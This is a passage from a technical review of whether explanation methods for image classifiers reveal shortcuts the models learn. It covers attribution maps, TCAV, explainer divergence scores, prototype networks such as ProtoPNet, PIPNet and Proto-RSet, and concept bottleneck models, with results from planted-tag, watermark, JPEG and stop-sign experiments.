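| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

In the gradient column, a defective model's map of a tagged X-ray moderately resembles the ideal map, which shows the tag alone (0.65). A healthy model's map of a tagged X-ray resembles that ideal almost as much (0.56). The two models' maps are moderately alike when both receive a tagged X-ray (0.51) and only weakly alike when both receive the same untagged X-ray (0.37).

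The small gap between 0.56 and 0.65 is the strongest evidence against attribution maps. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of healthy models matched the tag-only picture slightly better than those of defective models, at 0.76 against 0.71. An engineer who sees a bright tag in a map therefore learns little about whether the model relies on it. Some of the resemblance may come from the blank parts of the maps, because SSIM is also higher when two pictures are dark in the same places, but this affects the scores of both healthy and defective models.

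The blur was harder to detect. On hand X-rays, maps of defective models scored only 0.13 to 0.21 against the ideal map, so the methods performed poorly even when the experimenters knew where to look. However, another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

TCAV was less prone to false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the team supplied them as concepts, and did not flag them in healthy models. But when the team tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test could not distinguish defective models from healthy ones. Segmenting the images automatically to find concepts did not help much, because the tag came out as a separate segment in only 25% of examples.

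Training-example ranking had a more misleading weakness, because it could make a defective model look more trustworthy than a healthy one. Users may take it as a good sign if the most influential training images belong to the same class as the image in question. The share of same-class images was higher in defective models, presumably because all the tagged training images belonged to one class.

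### Whether weak similarity is a warning

Adebayo and colleagues infer from the unsuspected-shortcut measure that attribution maps would not alert the engineer. By their definition, this requires a high score, and only Guided Backpropagation has one. With the other three methods, healthy and defective models produce only weakly similar maps, even on images without a tag, and one could just as well take that difference as a warning sign.

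But it isn't a usable one, because the maps of healthy models also differ from one another. The study does not report how similar the maps of two healthy models are, but other researchers have measured something close to it. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared maps from two separately trained chest X-ray networks of the same design. The SSIM was 0.176 for SmoothGrad and 0.643 for XRAI, the most repeatable method. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports similar disagreement among networks that detect glaucoma, with median correlations generally between 0 and 0.25 for two of the designs. These experiments used different tasks and networks, so we can't compare their figures directly with the 0.39 for SmoothGrad, but they show that weak similarity is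 normal between models with the same training.

The engineer also has only one model, with no shortcut-free version to compare it with. OSCAR trains such a version, but only for an attribute that someone already suspects. Achara and colleagues found that OSCAR's correlations stayed stable when they retrained all three of its models from different random starting points, although individual maps can vary between training runs.

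Another problem with the unsuspected-shortcut measure is that it uses only images without the tag, as if the engineer never opened a tagged film. That is realistic for a rare shortcut, but in the hospital archive she would come across a tag almost immediately. The map would probably highlight the tag, and she could then use a flip test to settle whether it mattered. So whether the map exposes a common, visible shortcut depends largely on whether people react to what it highlights.

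### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 participants, who assessed a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The experimenters warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Participants saw | Healthy model, no warning | Healthy model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
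|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who received no warning, those who saw only predictions gave the defective model a 4, while those who saw any of the explanations gave it a 3. The paper reports all three differences as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the explanations made people less keen on the model without leading them to reject it. Only TCAV users who had received a warning rated it lower.

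Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning. This counts anything short of rejecting the model as a failure, although they also write that an effective explanation should make users less likely to recommend a defective model, and these methods did that. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV users still rated the healthy model 4, so they doubted the defective model specifically. Users of training-example ranking rated both models 3, which looks more like general caution.

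A difference of one point is weak evidence, though. Participants who had a warning but no explanations rated the defective model above the healthy one, which suggests that the medians are noisy. The participants were also not typical engineers, since only 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning.

If a flip test follows, an explanation only needs to make the engineer suspect the right feature. We can't tell from the medians whether it did, because a user could give a 3 without noticing the signal.

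*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) is more optimistic. The researchers added coughs to speech recordings so that an emotion-recognition model learned to rely on them. The explanations located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92, and the paper claims that they would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. However, a model trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance. The researchers think this was accurate, because a model trained on few coughs may well react to one. If so, an explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead someone looking for shortcuts.

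### Information that a program can find

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the finding that post-hoc explanations are ineffective. They argue that the earlier measures are hard to interpret, and that the scores for maps, concepts and training examples have different units, so they can't show which kind of explanation works best.

To demonstrate this, they made artificial heatmaps for models that classify simple shapes, with a stripe as the shortcut. The ideal heatmap marks the stripe for a defective model and the shape for a healthy one, except on images where even a defective model would not be expected to use the stripe. The random heatmap is pure noise.

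| Invented heatmap | Known shortcut | Unsuspected shortcut | False alarm | Explainer Divergence Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Noisy | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.702 |
| Random | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

By the reading guide above, the random heatmap would count as highly similar to the correct answer. The ideal heatmaps score 0.991 on the unsuspected-shortcut measure, which would suggest that healthy and defective models have almost identical maps. An SSIM score therefore means little without a baseline for the same images.

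Their alternative is to check whether a classifier can tell from an explanation alone what kind of model it came from:

1. Train 100 defective and 100 healthy networks from different random starting weights.
2. Take 70 of each, compute explanations for their predictions, and train a classifier to label every explanation "defective" or "healthy".
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the other 60 networks, using new images. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 is chance.

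The idea comes from information theory. If half of the explanations come from defective models, each label carries one bit of information. The average loss of the best possible classifier, in bits, is

loss = 1 − D(P_defective, P_healthy),

where P_defective and P_healthy are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers have an additional loss from their own errors, which made D hard to estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

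They tested real explanations on two collections of computer-generated images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid objects). The attribution method was Integrated Gradients. Accuracy on dSprites comes first, then accuracy on 3dshapes:

| Planted artefact | Attribution maps | Training-example ranking | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
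| Stripe | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.57 |

All the scores are above chance. The attribution maps on 3dshapes are the most surprising. The classifier was at least 98% accurate even on images that had no artefact and belonged to a class with no link to it, although Adebayo and colleagues had judged maps of images without an artefact to be uninformative.

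But an explanation can contain information that a person cannot find. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in those 3dshapes maps that would help a human observer, and they say that people often cannot identify the information. Their result contradicts the claim that the maps are uninformative, but it does not show that the engineer would find the shortcut.

The classifier also had training data that the engineer lacks. It learned from labelled explanations of 70 defective networks, all with the same artefact as the networks in the test. The data didn't include a description of the artefact, but it did include many examples of how the artefact changes an explanation. To produce similar data, the engineer would have to train many networks with the shortcut she doesn't know about.

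The classifier might still work on a shortcut it wasn't trained on if all shortcuts leave similar traces. For instance, networks that can rely on a shortcut such as a stripe may learn shapes less thoroughly, which could make their maps look different whatever the shortcut is. Training the classifier on networks with stripes and testing it on networks with squares would check this. The published scores come from training and testing on the same artefact, so they don't show whether the classifier works on a new one.

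More recent work tries to automate the search without such examples. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces how features inside an image network feed into one another. It flags a feature as spurious if the network relies on it for a class but the feature rarely occurs with that class in unbiased data, and it reports examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. This could catch shortcuts a person would never think of. However, 80% of the positive films in the hospital archive have a tag, so the method would presumably class the tag as a genuine sign of disease unless the engineer also had films from elsewhere. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge for current interpretability methods.

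### Maps that follow the picture

Researchers had suspected for years that attribution maps partly reflect the image instead of the model. A common check is to replace the network's weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it was probably following edges and textures. But *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a warning from 2023 that the scores used to compare the maps can stay deceptively high, because some of the image's structure survives the randomisation.

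Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, compared fully trained networks instead. They collected 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was spuriously correlated with the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was uncorrelated with the label. The third had no watermarks.

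Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same link and 0.79 on images where the watermark was balanced. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test set. If attribution maps show what a network has learned, they should give the watermark much more weight for the first group of networks than for the second.

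The team measured this by dividing the average attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means that the watermark gets no special emphasis. These are the ratios for watermarked pictures of cats, with an ordinary edge-detection filter, which knows nothing about any network, for comparison:

| Method | Watermark mostly on dogs in training | Watermark balanced in training | No watermark in training |
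|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation, which was tested in two variants. Every method emphasised the watermark for every kind of network, and most strongly for networks trained without watermarked images. Across all three kinds, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²). When Clark and colleagues compared only the first two kinds, the watermark's role in training explained 2% to 3% of the variation.

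The last figure slightly exaggerates the problem. It pools test images with and without watermarks, so most of the variation comes from adding the watermark. For watermarked images alone, the published means and standard errors imply that training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation. The maps therefore contain some information about the shortcut, which is consistent with what Cardozo and colleagues found. But an engineer with one network sees only a single map with a bright watermark, and she can't tell whether 1.9 is higher than it should be.

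Some of the map's emphasis on the watermark may also be accurate. The AUC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one, so the watermark evidently disturbed them, much as the cough did. A network trained on balanced data may treat the watermark as a suppressor variable and subtract it from the picture. In both cases the network reacts to the watermark without using it as a shortcut, and the map doesn't distinguish such a reaction from a shortcut.

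This defence can't explain the team's next experiment, in which they reversed the encoding of colours so that high numbers meant dark instead of bright. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same. Yet with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the attribution of its area. The formula for Integrated Gradients, which mostly behaved in the same way, suggests why. Pixel i receives

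a_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i dα,

where x is the image, S is the score for the class and b is a baseline image, usually all zeros. A pixel with the value 0 then gets no attribution, however much the network depends on it. A white tag stands out in the usual encoding partly because white has the highest value. A black bar could go unmarked even if the network relied on it.

The team found a similar pattern when they planted a shortcut in the overall brightness of animal and vehicle photographs. With four of the five methods, the attribution to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was. Deconvolution was the exception and behaved roughly as hoped.

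### What this does to earlier discoveries

Clark and colleagues challenge the horse watermark example in particular. Their results suggest that LRP might have highlighted the tag even if the classifier had ignored it. The discovery still stands, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did for the COVID-19 networks. But the idea that the maps alone had revealed what these models learned looks weaker. The maps may have worked mainly by drawing attention to conspicuous features, some of which turned out to be shortcuts.

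That would still help find unsuspected shortcuts, but only conspicuous ones, and an edge filter would reveal many of the same ones. Success with planted tags and watermarks would then overstate how well these methods find subtle shortcuts.

Clark and colleagues did not test LIME, Grad-CAM, concept tests or training-example ranking, and gradient SHAP differs from the patch-based SHAP that did well on hospital tags in the direct comparison. Clark and colleagues also used a small convolutional network and default settings, whereas the horse classifier used Fisher vectors. In the deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined, relevance fell mostly on the horse and rider, so LRP does not always highlight whatever stands out. No published reply to Clark and colleagues seems to have appeared yet. Defenders of LRP will probably point to the default settings, since some of them recommend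 tuning the method. Clark and colleagues answer that tuning usually needs annotations of the correct regions, which an engineer looking for an unsuspected shortcut does not have.

None of these studies tested an inherently interpretable model, so a weakness in post-hoc maps is not evidence that built-in explanations do better. The small networks that choose AIM's cells, or the generator behind Attri-Net's maps, might also respond to a bright tag whether or not the final prediction depends on it. The three training sets that Clark and colleagues used would be a good test of this. For a prototype network, one would check whether the watermark appears among the stored examples when it was mostly on dogs in training, but not when it was balanced.

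## Whether prototype networks show the shortcuts they learn

An engineer can check a prototype network for unsuspected shortcuts by looking through the stored examples for each class, but the examples may not show them. Experiments have found that a ProtoPNet, the best-known design, can rely almost completely on a shortcut that none of its stored examples clearly shows. If the network relies on tags, for instance, the engineer may look through all the examples for a class, typically ten, without finding a clear case of a tagged corner.

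### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

Rudin and several colleagues introduced ProtoPNet in 2019. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, describe how it classifies an image:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a coarse grid, typically of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, often 128 of them, that describes one patch of the image.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The model computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and every cell, and converts it into a similarity, log( (d² + 1) / (d² + 0.0001) ).
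3. The highest similarity anywhere on the grid becomes the prototype's score.
4. The last layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each class. The class with the highest total wins.

During training, the model periodically replaces each prototype with the closest cell from any training image of the same class. This step, called projection, lets a user see which training image each prototype came from. To show where a prototype matched, the software enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image and displays it as a heatmap.

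Suppose the "disease" class in the X-ray archive has one prototype taken from a tagged corner and another from a lung. In a new film, the tag is at a squared distance of 0.01 from the first prototype, and the closest lung patch is at a squared distance of 1 from the second. The similarities are 4.6 and 0.7. If both weights are 1, the tag contributes over six times as much to the "disease" total as the lung, and a reader can see this in the last layer.

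The last layer receives only the prototypes' scores, so a tag can affect the prediction only if at least one prototype responds to it. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) therefore expect spurious features to appear among the prototypes, where a user can spot them. One could then delete the prototype by setting its weights to zero. However, a user may not be able to tell that a prototype responds to a tag.

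### A yellow square on every stop sign

Gautam and colleagues tested the idea on five classes of traffic signs. They added a yellow square, resembling a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training images. The trained network recognised every stop sign with a square but only about 6% of those without one, so it relied almost entirely on the square.

None of the ten heatmaps for the stop-sign class clearly marked the square. Two of them seemed to cover part of it, and accuracy on signs with squares fell only when the team removed one or both of these two prototypes. The team then retrained the last layer, which gave the other eight prototypes new weights. They did the same with a second network, for which only half of the training stop signs had squares, removing the two prototypes that looked suspicious there. The table gives the accuracy on stop signs:

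| Training signs with a square | Test signs | Original network | Suspects removed | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | with square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| 100% | without square | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| 50% | with square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | without square | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |

In the first network, removing the suspect prototypes seemed to work until retraining brought accuracy on signs with squares back to 88.8%. Retraining changed only how much each remaining prototype counted, so those prototypes must already have carried information about the square. An engineer who relied on the heatmaps would have concluded that only two of the ten prototypes had a problem.

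She might still have become suspicious, because every prototype came from a photograph with a yellow square. But every stop sign in the training set had a yellow square, so she could have learned this by browsing the data.

### How the square got into the other prototypes

The training method probably explains much of this. ProtoPNet is trained to place prototypes close to patches from their own class and far from patches of other classes. A square that appears on all stop signs and on no other sign is ideal for both goals, and neither goal requires the ten prototypes of a class to differ from one another. Bontempelli and colleagues also noticed that projection tends to pull prototypes towards spurious features, so they turned it off in their experiments.

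The convolutional network adds to the problem by mixing information from different parts of the image, as in AIM. A cell over the letters "ST" can also contain information about the square below them. A prototype taken from that cell looks like lettering but partly encodes the square.

The heatmap can't show this. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, each of the 49 cells covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Enlarging the grid treats everything in a cell as if it came from the block underneath, regardless of how the network computed the cell. So ProtoPNet's final vote is faithful by design, but the picture showing what each vote is about may not be. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes the visualisation as a post-hoc step separate from the model.

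### Tracing each prototype back to the pixels

Gautam and colleagues replaced the enlarged grid with prototypical relevance propagation, their post-hoc method for explaining an inherently interpretable model. It assigns a prototype's score to the best-matching cell, divides that score among the cell's 128 numbers according to how closely each matches the prototype, and then uses layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the result back to the pixels.

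The new maps were more faithful than the old ones in one test. The team started with a random image and added the pixels of a real photograph in order of importance. The prototypes' scores rose faster when the order came from the new maps. On the horse photographs with the source tag, the built-in heatmap for one prototype covered the lower left corner, so it was unclear whether the grass or the text mattered, while the new map highlighted the text.

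However, these maps inherit the weaknesses of relevance propagation. Clark and colleagues found that the method emphasised a watermark even in networks that had never seen one in training, and one of the variants they tested belongs to the same family of rules that Gautam and colleagues used. A bright yellow square on one of the new maps therefore does not prove that the prototype relies on the square. We have better evidence for the first network, because the retraining experiment did not depend on any map.

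### When only half the signs had squares

The network trained with squares on half of the stop signs is harder to interpret. On a test sign with a square, the new maps highlighted the square for all ten prototypes, seven of them strongly. Yet the network recognised 94.6% of stop signs without squares, so it could also use other features.

Gautam and colleagues point out that accuracy on signs with squares stayed at 100% after the two suspected prototypes were removed, and they take this as further evidence that the built-in heatmaps were misleading. This evidence is weak, because a network that recognises most stop signs by other features might score nearly 100% even if the deletion had stopped it from using the square at all. The gap in accuracy between signs with and without squares is more informative. It stayed at 5 to 7 percentage points throughout, which suggests that the remaining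 prototypes still made some use of the square.

A more revealing test would have been to add the square to other signs and count how many the network then called stop signs. Removing a feature may not reveal most of a model's reliance on it, as with the mixed X-ray model. Without testing the square on other signs, we can't tell whether the ten highlighted squares exposed a strong shortcut or greatly exaggerated a weak one.

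In another experiment, they put the square on 15% of the training stop signs and labelled those signs "speed limit", as an attacker might. The trained network recognised 96% of ordinary stop signs but only 1% of those with a square. This time the built-in display revealed the shortcut, because one of the ten speed-limit prototypes showed the square. Deleting that prototype raised accuracy on stop signs with squares to only 6.5%, and retraining the last layer then lowered it to 2.5%.

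The network had therefore exposed its shortcut, even though deleting the prototype didn't remove the shortcut. An engineer who saw a stop sign with a sticky note among the speed-limit prototypes would have good reason to investigate. The prototype may have stood out because it looked nothing like the other nine, whereas a square on a correctly labeled stop sign is easy to overlook.

### Ten maps for each image

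Prototypes can also make post-hoc explanations more useful. Gautam and colleagues sorted the training stop signs into two groups using ten relevance maps per image, one for each prototype. For comparison, they applied spectral relevance analysis to the same networks with a single map per image. The table shows the share of images that each approach sorted correctly by whether they had a square, using the best of five clustering methods for the ten maps:

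| Training set | Ten maps per image | One map per image |
|---|---|---|
| Squares on half of the stop signs | 100% | 65% |
| Squares on a fifth of the stop signs | 98% | 73% |
| Squares on 15%, labelled "speed limit" | 99% | 98% |

The 73% overstates how well the analysis worked, because it put almost all the images into one group. These results suggest that combining the two kinds of explanation can work better than the post-hoc method alone. However, the experimenters knew there were two groups to find, and the best clustering method was different in each row. An engineer without labels for the squares couldn't have known which method to choose.

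### A shortcut that looks like nothing

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested a shortcut that, unlike the yellow square, people can hardly see. Using photographs of 200 bird species, they chose 100 species at random and saved their training images with strong JPEG compression, which makes files smaller by discarding detail and leaves faint traces. Something similar could easily happen in practice if, for example, one hospital compresses its X-rays and another doesn't.

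The researchers then gave the trained ProtoPNets compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs. On a compressed photograph, the display looked sensible, matching a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head in the picture. On the uncompressed version, the similarity between the two heads dropped sharply, although the two versions look almost the same to a person. Accuracy dropped too, which supports the conclusion that the networks had partly relied on the compression.

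A user would have seen a head matched to a head and concluded that the network recognised heads. The prototype encodes the compression, but people interpret a picture by what they can see in it, so showing them the prototype would not reveal the shortcut. A sharper heatmap would not help much, since the compression traces cover the whole bird.

In another experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues changed pixels by amounts too small to notice, and ProtoPNets then matched a head prototype to a bird's stomach with even higher similarity than before. The networks still classified the birds correctly. The effect requires deliberately designed noise, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary shortcuts, but it confirms that two patches can be similar to the network without looking similar to a person.

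### Forbidding a prototype instead of deleting it

Bontempelli and colleagues accept that ProtoPNets learn shortcuts but think people can correct them by marking bad prototypes. Their method, ProtoPDebug, shows a user the training images that activate each prototype most strongly. If the user marks a match as spurious, the software cuts out that patch and adds it to a list of forbidden ones. It then trains the network further with the penalty

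L = (1/v) Σ_y max act(p, f),

where v is the number of classes, act(p, f) is the similarity between a prototype p and a forbidden patch f, and the maximum is over all the prototypes and forbidden patches of class y. Deletion leaves the other prototypes as they were, but this penalty pushes every prototype in the class away from the forbidden patch. That directly addresses the problem of a shortcut spread over several prototypes.

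They tested it in three settings:

- **Planted squares.** Three of five bird species had coloured squares in training and none had them in the test. Given one example of each square, ProtoPDebug matched a network trained on clean images. A rival method did worse even when it received an outline of the relevant region for every training image.
- **Natural backgrounds.** On five species whose backgrounds had misled ProtoPNet, users rejected prototypes showing branches and sky. In one species, a chain then took the place of the branches and needed another correction. The average share of a prototype's activation that fell on the bird rose from 68% to 88%, and the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.56 to 0.62.
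- **COVID-19 X-rays.** Using the kind of mixed-source data that DeGrave and colleagues had criticised, the team rejected prototypes on arms, elbows and areas outside the body. F1 on images from other sources rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

The experiment with planted squares shows that ProtoPDebug can remove a shortcut, but it doesn't test whether prototypes expose shortcuts, because the experimenters added the squares themselves. The other two settings are better evidence, because people found real spurious features by looking at the prototypes, including some that appeared only after an earlier correction. But these people knew the datasets had such problems, and branches, sky and elbows are easy to recognise.

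The X-ray result is also less impressive than the doubling makes it seem. If F1 is averaged over the two classes, calling every patient positive would score about 0.26 on this test set, and tossing a coin would score about 0.49. The corrected network would then have done only slightly better than chance. It may also still have relied on spurious features that nobody had marked.

Bontempelli and colleagues turned off projection to be fair to the ordinary ProtoPNet, but this also removed the tie between each prototype and an actual training patch. A network that moves its prototypes towards a shortcut will perform worse at another hospital, but its reliance on the shortcut may be easier to detect.

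### Newer prototype networks

Researchers have since proposed many variants, but *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey, concludes that prototype models are not yet a competitive alternative to post-hoc explanation. Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with two later designs, ProtoPool and PIPNet, on four photo datasets. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes. PIPNet stores no prototype vectors and learns to assign two altered copies of the same image patch to the same prototype.

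Researchers found that a ProtoPNet prototype often seems to show one clear concept in a single photograph but stands for several concepts across many photographs. ProtoPNet's designers had suggested pruning prototypes that focus on the background, but on bird photographs this cut the number from 2,000 to about 1,892 without reliably removing the background ones. On an average photograph, about 1,348 of the 2,000 were active, meaning their similarity was more than a tenth of the strongest. A user normally sees only the top few, so a shortcut spread thinly over the rest would be hard to notice.

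PIPNet did best overall. It had about 68 active prototypes per photograph, and they responded to more clearly separated parts of the image. Its prototypes also changed least when the researchers made slight changes to the images, such as mild JPEG compression. That might help it avoid a compression shortcut, but the study planted no shortcuts, so we don't know whether PIPNet would expose one. It does respond to backgrounds, which its prototypes often covered on two of the collections.

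Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, planted a shortcut by putting coloured squares on the training images of 100 of 200 bird species, with a different colour for each species. They then asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a coloured square. The participants removed 81 prototypes on average, which shows that people without special training can find a visible shortcut among prototypes when they know what to look for. But the number removed varied widely between participants (standard deviation 45), even though they were all looking at the same network.

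The software, Proto-RSet, keeps the prototypes fixed and looks for other weights that fit the training data almost equally well. Near the best weights w*, it approximates the training loss as

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. All weights with a loss below a chosen limit then form an ellipsoid. Removing prototype j means finding a point in the ellipsoid where its weight is zero, and if there is none, the software warns the user.

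This takes seconds, and accuracy on validation images fell by only 0.5 percentage points on average. The method guarantees that the removed prototypes have no weight, but the network may still use the squares. To keep the loss low, the method can shift weight to other prototypes that respond to the squares, as retraining did with the stop signs.

The software's warning against removing a prototype may be more useful for exposing shortcuts than the removals themselves. In a network for classifying skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues identified ten of 21 prototypes that either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software warned against removing the last one, which also seemed to focus on the wrong thing, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They present this as the software preventing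 an unreasonable change. But someone looking for a shortcut should investigate a prototype that seems irrelevant yet affects accuracy this much. Either the heatmap is misleading and the prototype does respond to the lesion, or the network depends heavily on something else in the picture. Covering the highlighted area in some test images, and then covering only the lesion, would help to tell which.

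## Whether concept bottlenecks show the shortcuts they learn

With ProtoPNet, the user sees a prototype picture and has to guess what in it the network responds to. A concept bottleneck model instead names each intermediate result, so if it predicts disease because of an enlarged heart, the user reads "enlarged heart". However, the name comes from the training labels and stays the same even if the network responds to something else. These models can therefore show a shortcut clearly if it is on the list of concepts, but otherwise they can hide it under another concept's name.

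### Two stages

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and turned it into a general recipe for neural networks. The prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where g turns an image x into a list of concept scores ĉ = g(x), and f predicts the label from those scores alone. Each training image needs labels for the concepts as well as the final label. There are three ways of training the two stages:

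- **Independent.** g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f separately learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- **Sequential.** g learns first, in the same way, and f then learns from the scores that g produces.
- **Joint.** Both learn together by minimising L_label + λ·L_concepts, where each L is a prediction error and λ sets how much the concepts count.

Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The models graded knees about as accurately as ordinary networks, but misclassified 20% to 24% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for ordinary networks.

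The team also tried to read the same concepts from an ordinary network after training. Linear classifiers applied to its internal features got about 9% of the bird concepts wrong, while the bottleneck models got 3% wrong. So if users want to read particular concepts, it helps to train the model to predict them.

### One tag in three places

Suppose a hospital trains a bottleneck model on the X-ray archive, and the model relies on the printed tag. In every row of the table below, the model gives a patient with a normal heart a 5% probability of disease without a tag and 73% with one. A flip test would therefore give the same result in every row, but the user sees something different in each.

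| Where the shortcut sits | Log odds of disease | Scores when the film has a tag |
|---|---|---|
| Between concepts and label | −3 + 2 × heart + 4 × tag | heart 0, tag 1 |
| Inside the concept predictor | −3 + 4 × heart | heart 1 |
| Outside the concept list | −5 + 40 × heart | heart 0.15 (0.05 without the tag) |

In the first row, "tag" is one of the concepts and has the largest weight, so anyone who reads the final step will find it, provided that step is readable. The bird models had a linear final step with 22,400 weights, but the knee models used a small neural network, so a user would have to change the concept scores and see how the prediction changed.

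In the second row, the tag is not on the list. The concept predictor has learned to predict "enlarged heart" when it detects a tag, perhaps because most tagged patients in training had enlarged hearts. The resulting explanation sounds reasonable: this patient has an enlarged heart, and enlarged hearts indicate disease. A doctor looking at the film could notice that the heart is normal. This is an advantage over an ordinary network, which outputs only a diagnosis that may be hard to check. But the mistake appears only on films that show a tag and a normal heart, or an enlarged heart and no tag, and the hospital's own data may contain few of these. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that concept predictors can score well on skewed validation data by using spurious correlations.

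In the third row, the heart score is right, because 0.15 still means "no". But the tag has raised the score from 0.05, and the final step has learned to use the difference, an effect called leakage. The tag is not a concept, so no score is listed under its name.

### Whether the scores come from the right pixels

Koh and colleagues' own results include some evidence of shortcuts inside the concept predictor. They created TravelingBirds, the dataset with changed backgrounds that was later used to test AIM's masks. Ordinary networks misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. The bottleneck models probably did better because many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds.

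The bottleneck models therefore partly avoided the shortcut, but they did not expose their remaining reliance on it. On birds pasted onto new scenes, their error was at least twice as high as on the original photographs, and the share of wrong concepts rose from about 3% to 7%. In the independently trained model, f learned only from true concepts, so any reliance on the background must have been in the concept predictor. The pasting itself may explain part of the increase. But a user would not have learned about any part that the background caused from the 112 concept names, because they all describe birds.

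*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used three attribution methods to look for the pixels behind each concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) adds that concepts with similar scores often have similar maps. A map that seems to mark the right part may therefore mislead a user who doesn't compare it with the maps for other concepts.

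This evidence is weak because it relies on the kind of gradient-based map that Clark and colleagues found to depend more on the image than on the network. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspect that existing methods may not suit these models.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, have better evidence because they changed the images. If a network reads tail colour from the tail, covering the tail should change the score, while covering the head should not. They blacked out the area relevant to a concept, then areas relevant only to other concepts, and measured the average change in the concept's score, which runs from 0 to 1. The photographs showed birds or, in a collection called COCO, everyday objects such as bowls and spoons. The change from covering the relevant area comes first:

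| Model | Birds | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 0.053 / 0.052 | not tested |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |

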